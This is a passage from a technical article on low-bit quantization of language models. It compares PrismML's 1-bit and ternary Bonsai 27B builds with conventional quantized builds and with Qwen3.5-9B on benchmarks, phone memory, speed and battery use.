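The simplest approach, post-training quantization, rounds the weights of a finished model. It needs little computation, but the model does not adjust to the rounding errors. These errors are small at 4 bits but large at 1 or 2 bits, and each layer passes its errors on to the next.

Quantization-aware training, which Google used for Gemma 4, lets the model adjust to rounding. The software computes each answer with rounded weights but applies the corrections to a full-precision copy. In the example above, the weight 0.06 acts as +0.34 in the 1-bit format. If a training step lowers the copy by 0.1, to −0.04, the weight then acts as −0.34. Most small changes to a weight don't change its rounded value, so they don't show which way to adjust it. Developers get around this by calculating the corrections as if the rounding step weren't there.

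A developer can also combine the two. Mirai Labs first rounded the finished Qwen3.5-9B, then used distillation with the rounding in the loop. It hasn't finished measuring the quality of the result.

Microsoft Research trains its BitNet models with low-bit weights from the start. This approach requires a full training run for every new model, and the largest models made this way have only about 2 billion parameters, according to Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*. PrismML instead converts a finished model. Its model cards describe the resulting format but not the conversion. The conversion probably involves more than rounding, because the conventional "2-bit" build of the same model uses more than twice as many bits as PrismML's version and scores lower.

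### What compression costs at 4, 2 and 1 bits

PrismML ran the original model, its compressed versions and Google's Gemma 4 31B on the same servers, with the same settings and reasoning mode on. The average covers 15 benchmarks.

| Model and build | Actual bits per weight | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 16 | 54 GB | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 85.0 |
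| Qwen3.6-27B, "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB (7.2 GB as shipped) | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, original | 16 | 61.5 GB | 84.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, "4-bit" | 6.0 | 23.3 GB | 83.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, "2-bit" | 3.0 | 11.8 GB | 73.3 |

Qwen3.6-27B loses almost nothing when reduced to about 5 bits. This agrees with the phone test, where a 4-bit Qwen3.5-9B scored about as well on graduate-level science as the full-precision model. Conventional builds at about 3 bits lose 11 to 12 points. Both Bonsai versions use fewer bits than those builds and score higher, so the method matters as well as the number of bits. PrismML has an interest in this result and chose which builds to test, but two base models from different companies show the same drop between 4 and 2 bits.

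The cost also depends heavily on the task.

| Category | Original | Ternary | 1-bit | 1-bit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 3.7 |
| Programming | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 6.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.2 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 9.8 |
| Following instructions | 78.5 | 71.8 | 65.7 | 12.7 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 13.0 |
| Software tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 14.0 |

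PrismML wrote that mathematics and coding were "nearly untouched" and that tool calling stayed "within a few points of full precision". This is fair for the ternary version but not for the 1-bit one, the only version meant for phones. The 1-bit model lost 14 points on tool use and 11.4 on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three programming tests.

The 1-bit model's loss in mathematics is small partly because some of the tests are easy. The original model scored 99.4 on MATH-500 and 95.3 on GSM8K, and the 1-bit model scored 1.4 and 2.5 points lower. On the harder AIME 2026, the score fell from 93.3 to 87.1, a difference of about two questions out of 30.

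The phrase "90 percent of the original" also makes the loss sound smaller than it is. The original got about 15 of every 100 answers wrong and the 1-bit model got 24 wrong, an increase of 60 percent. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, the error rate rose from 6.6 to 17.3 percent.

### Reasoning and knowledge break down differently

The conventional "2-bit" build and 1-bit Bonsai have similar averages, but they lose different abilities.

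| Test | Original | "2-bit" build | 1-bit Bonsai |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 93.3 | 57.5 | 87.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.8 | 56.4 | 76.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 93.4 | 88.9 | 82.8 |

The conventional build still does well on exam questions but fails at problems that need long reasoning, because small errors in the probabilities add up over a long answer. Exam questions need less reasoning and give the model options to choose from, so, as PrismML points out, casual testing misses the damage.

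By contrast, Bonsai reasons much better than the conventional build but does worse on the exam. Limits on how many facts a model can store may explain this. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store 2 bits of facts per parameter, so the original could hold up to about 55 billion bits. The 1-bit file contains only 31 billion bits, so compression must have removed facts if the original was near its limit. Reasoning methods take up less room and may have survived compression, or PrismML may have restored them by further training. NVIDIA's pruned models also lost general knowledge before trained skills. But PrismML's 15 benchmarks include no test of plain factual recall, so this explanation is a guess.

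### "Intelligence density"

PrismML's headline measure is intelligence density, which divides a score by the size of the model:

density = −log₂(1 − score ÷ 100) ÷ size in GB

The 1-bit model has a density of 0.53, compared with 0.05 for the original and 0.20 for the "2-bit" build. Density strongly favors small files. A model with 1 billion parameters takes up 0.5 GB at 4 bits, and if it scored only 20 on the same benchmarks, its density would be 0.64, higher than Bonsai's, though few people would prefer it. Density doesn't show which model scores highest among those that fit on a phone, which is the useful comparison.

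### Memory, speed and battery on the iPhone

PrismML says an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets one app use about 6 GB. In MLX, 1-bit Bonsai's memory use peaked at 5.9 GB with a context of 4,000 tokens and 6.3 GB with 10,000. Without further compression, it therefore exceeds the limit at around 5,000 tokens.

PrismML's remedy is to compress the KV cache too, storing it at 4 bits, which shrinks it to about a quarter of its size and would allow a context of about 20,000 tokens. Bonsai seems to tolerate this well. Neurohive reports that rounding the cache changed Bonsai's output probabilities 12 to 15 times less than the original model's when each model was continuing its own text.

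The 6 GB limit may not be exact. Qwen3.5-9B used a measured peak of 6.9 GB on an iPhone 17 Pro in the August test, so either some apps can use more than 6 GB or the two companies count memory differently. The ternary version needs 8.4 GB with a context of 4,000 tokens, and PrismML says it does not fit on an iPhone.

On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, the 1-bit model writes 11 tokens per second. The phone's memory bandwidth limits it to about 18, because MLX has to read 4.3 GB for each token. The 9B models in the August test wrote between 10 and 17 tokens per second, so Bonsai is about as fast despite having three times as many parameters. PrismML also supplies a draft model for speculative decoding. It speeds up writing by 37 percent on a data-center chip but doesn't yet help on Apple's chips, so PrismML leaves it off there.

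In a continuous run, the phone sustained 10.8 tokens per second and generated 672 tokens for each percent of battery. At that rate, an hour of generation would use about 58 percent of the battery. A 16,000-token answer would take about 25 minutes and use about 24 percent. PrismML describes the energy figures as approximate. Its video of image tasks on the phone leaves out the time spent processing the image, which was done before the demonstration started.

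### Independent evidence

Bonsai meets the rules of the August phone test. With 8,000 tokens of context, the 1-bit version needs about 4.4 GB and the ternary version about 7.7 GB, both under the 8 GB limit. Liquid AI listed both among the models in its Pipette platform at launch, but the launch article by Artificial Analysis doesn't discuss or score either version.

The timings suggest the 1-bit version was not among the 33 builds that ran on the iPhone 17 Pro. At PrismML's speeds, the phone would need 9 seconds to read the test's 1,024-token prompt and 23 seconds to write 256 tokens, or 32 seconds in all, while the slowest build that ran took 26.7 seconds. Bonsai may have failed to run, or Liquid AI may have timed it only on other devices. Liquid AI's iPhone timings use llama.cpp, while PrismML's use MLX. Artificial Analysis marks a model as not running on a phone if it doesn't fit or takes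 too long, and Bonsai is at risk of both.

There is little other outside evidence. *Bonsai-27B for hipfire (.hfq)*, a conversion for AMD graphics chips, reports a KL divergence of 0.63 for the 1-bit version and 0.54 for the ternary one, presumably measured against the original model. If so, compression changed the model's predictions a great deal, since the student and teacher in the three-token example of distillation differed by only about 0.1. But KL divergence counts every change, including harmless changes in wording, so it doesn't measure how much worse the answers are.

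Users disagree about the model. On the discussion page of PrismML's *Bonsai-27B-gguf*, a user in one thread calls the 1-bit version "phenomenal", while another thread is titled "totaly garbage". In a third, a user reports that the ternary version's Russian is much worse and that it slips into English. None of PrismML's 15 benchmarks tests Russian, so they wouldn't reveal such a problem.

Several companies are now running their own tests. The Decoder reports that PrismML's chief executive, Babak Hassibi, confirmed that Apple is among those testing the models for speed, power use and performance, and described the talks as very early.

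### A 9B model at 4 bits or a 27B model at 1 bit

A phone with roughly 6 GB available for a model can run either Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits or Bonsai at 1 bit. PrismML compared Bonsai only with builds of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, none of which fits on a phone. However, six of PrismML's benchmarks also appear on Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.5-9B, which allows a rough comparison.

| Test | Content | Qwen3.5-9B, 16-bit | 1-bit Bonsai | Ternary Bonsai |
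|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Exam questions | 91.1 | 82.8 | 88.1 |
| IFEval | Simple instructions | 91.5 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| IFBench | Less familiar instructions | 64.5 | 52.4 | 58.5 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 79.1 | 61.3 | 73.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 70.1 | 60.5 | 69.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 65.6 | 76.4 | 82.8 |

The 9B model beats 1-bit Bonsai on five of the six tests, by 8 to 18 points. It also beats the ternary version on the same five, though by only about a point on the image test. Bonsai is ahead only in programming, where the 1-bit version leads by 11 points.

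PrismML and Alibaba ran their tests separately, so small differences mean little. PrismML's setup may also give lower scores on some tests. It gave the uncompressed Qwen3.6-27B 88.9 on IFEval, less than Alibaba reported for the 9B model, which is a third the size and a generation older. The 9B scores are for 16-bit weights, but the evidence above suggests that a 4-bit copy would lose little. The table leaves out mathematics, Bonsai's strongest subject, because the two companies used different tests for it. Still, the 18-point gap on tool use is too large for test settings alone to explain.

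Bonsai leads the 9B model by 11 points on LiveCodeBench, about twice the gap between Alibaba's and Artificial Analysis's scores for gpt-oss-120b on that test, so Bonsai is probably better at programming. But PrismML warns that Bonsai isn't yet strong at long programming jobs that involve several files and repeated testing, and plans a separate version for them.

Artificial Analysis plans to compare models by the memory they use instead of at a single level of quantization, which would allow a fairer comparison between a heavily compressed large model and a lightly compressed small one. Until those results exist, the evidence favors the 9B model at 4 bits for an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools and reads images, and Bonsai for short programming problems. Neither suits someone who wants an answer within a minute, since at 11 tokens per second Bonsai could write only about 660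 tokens in that time.
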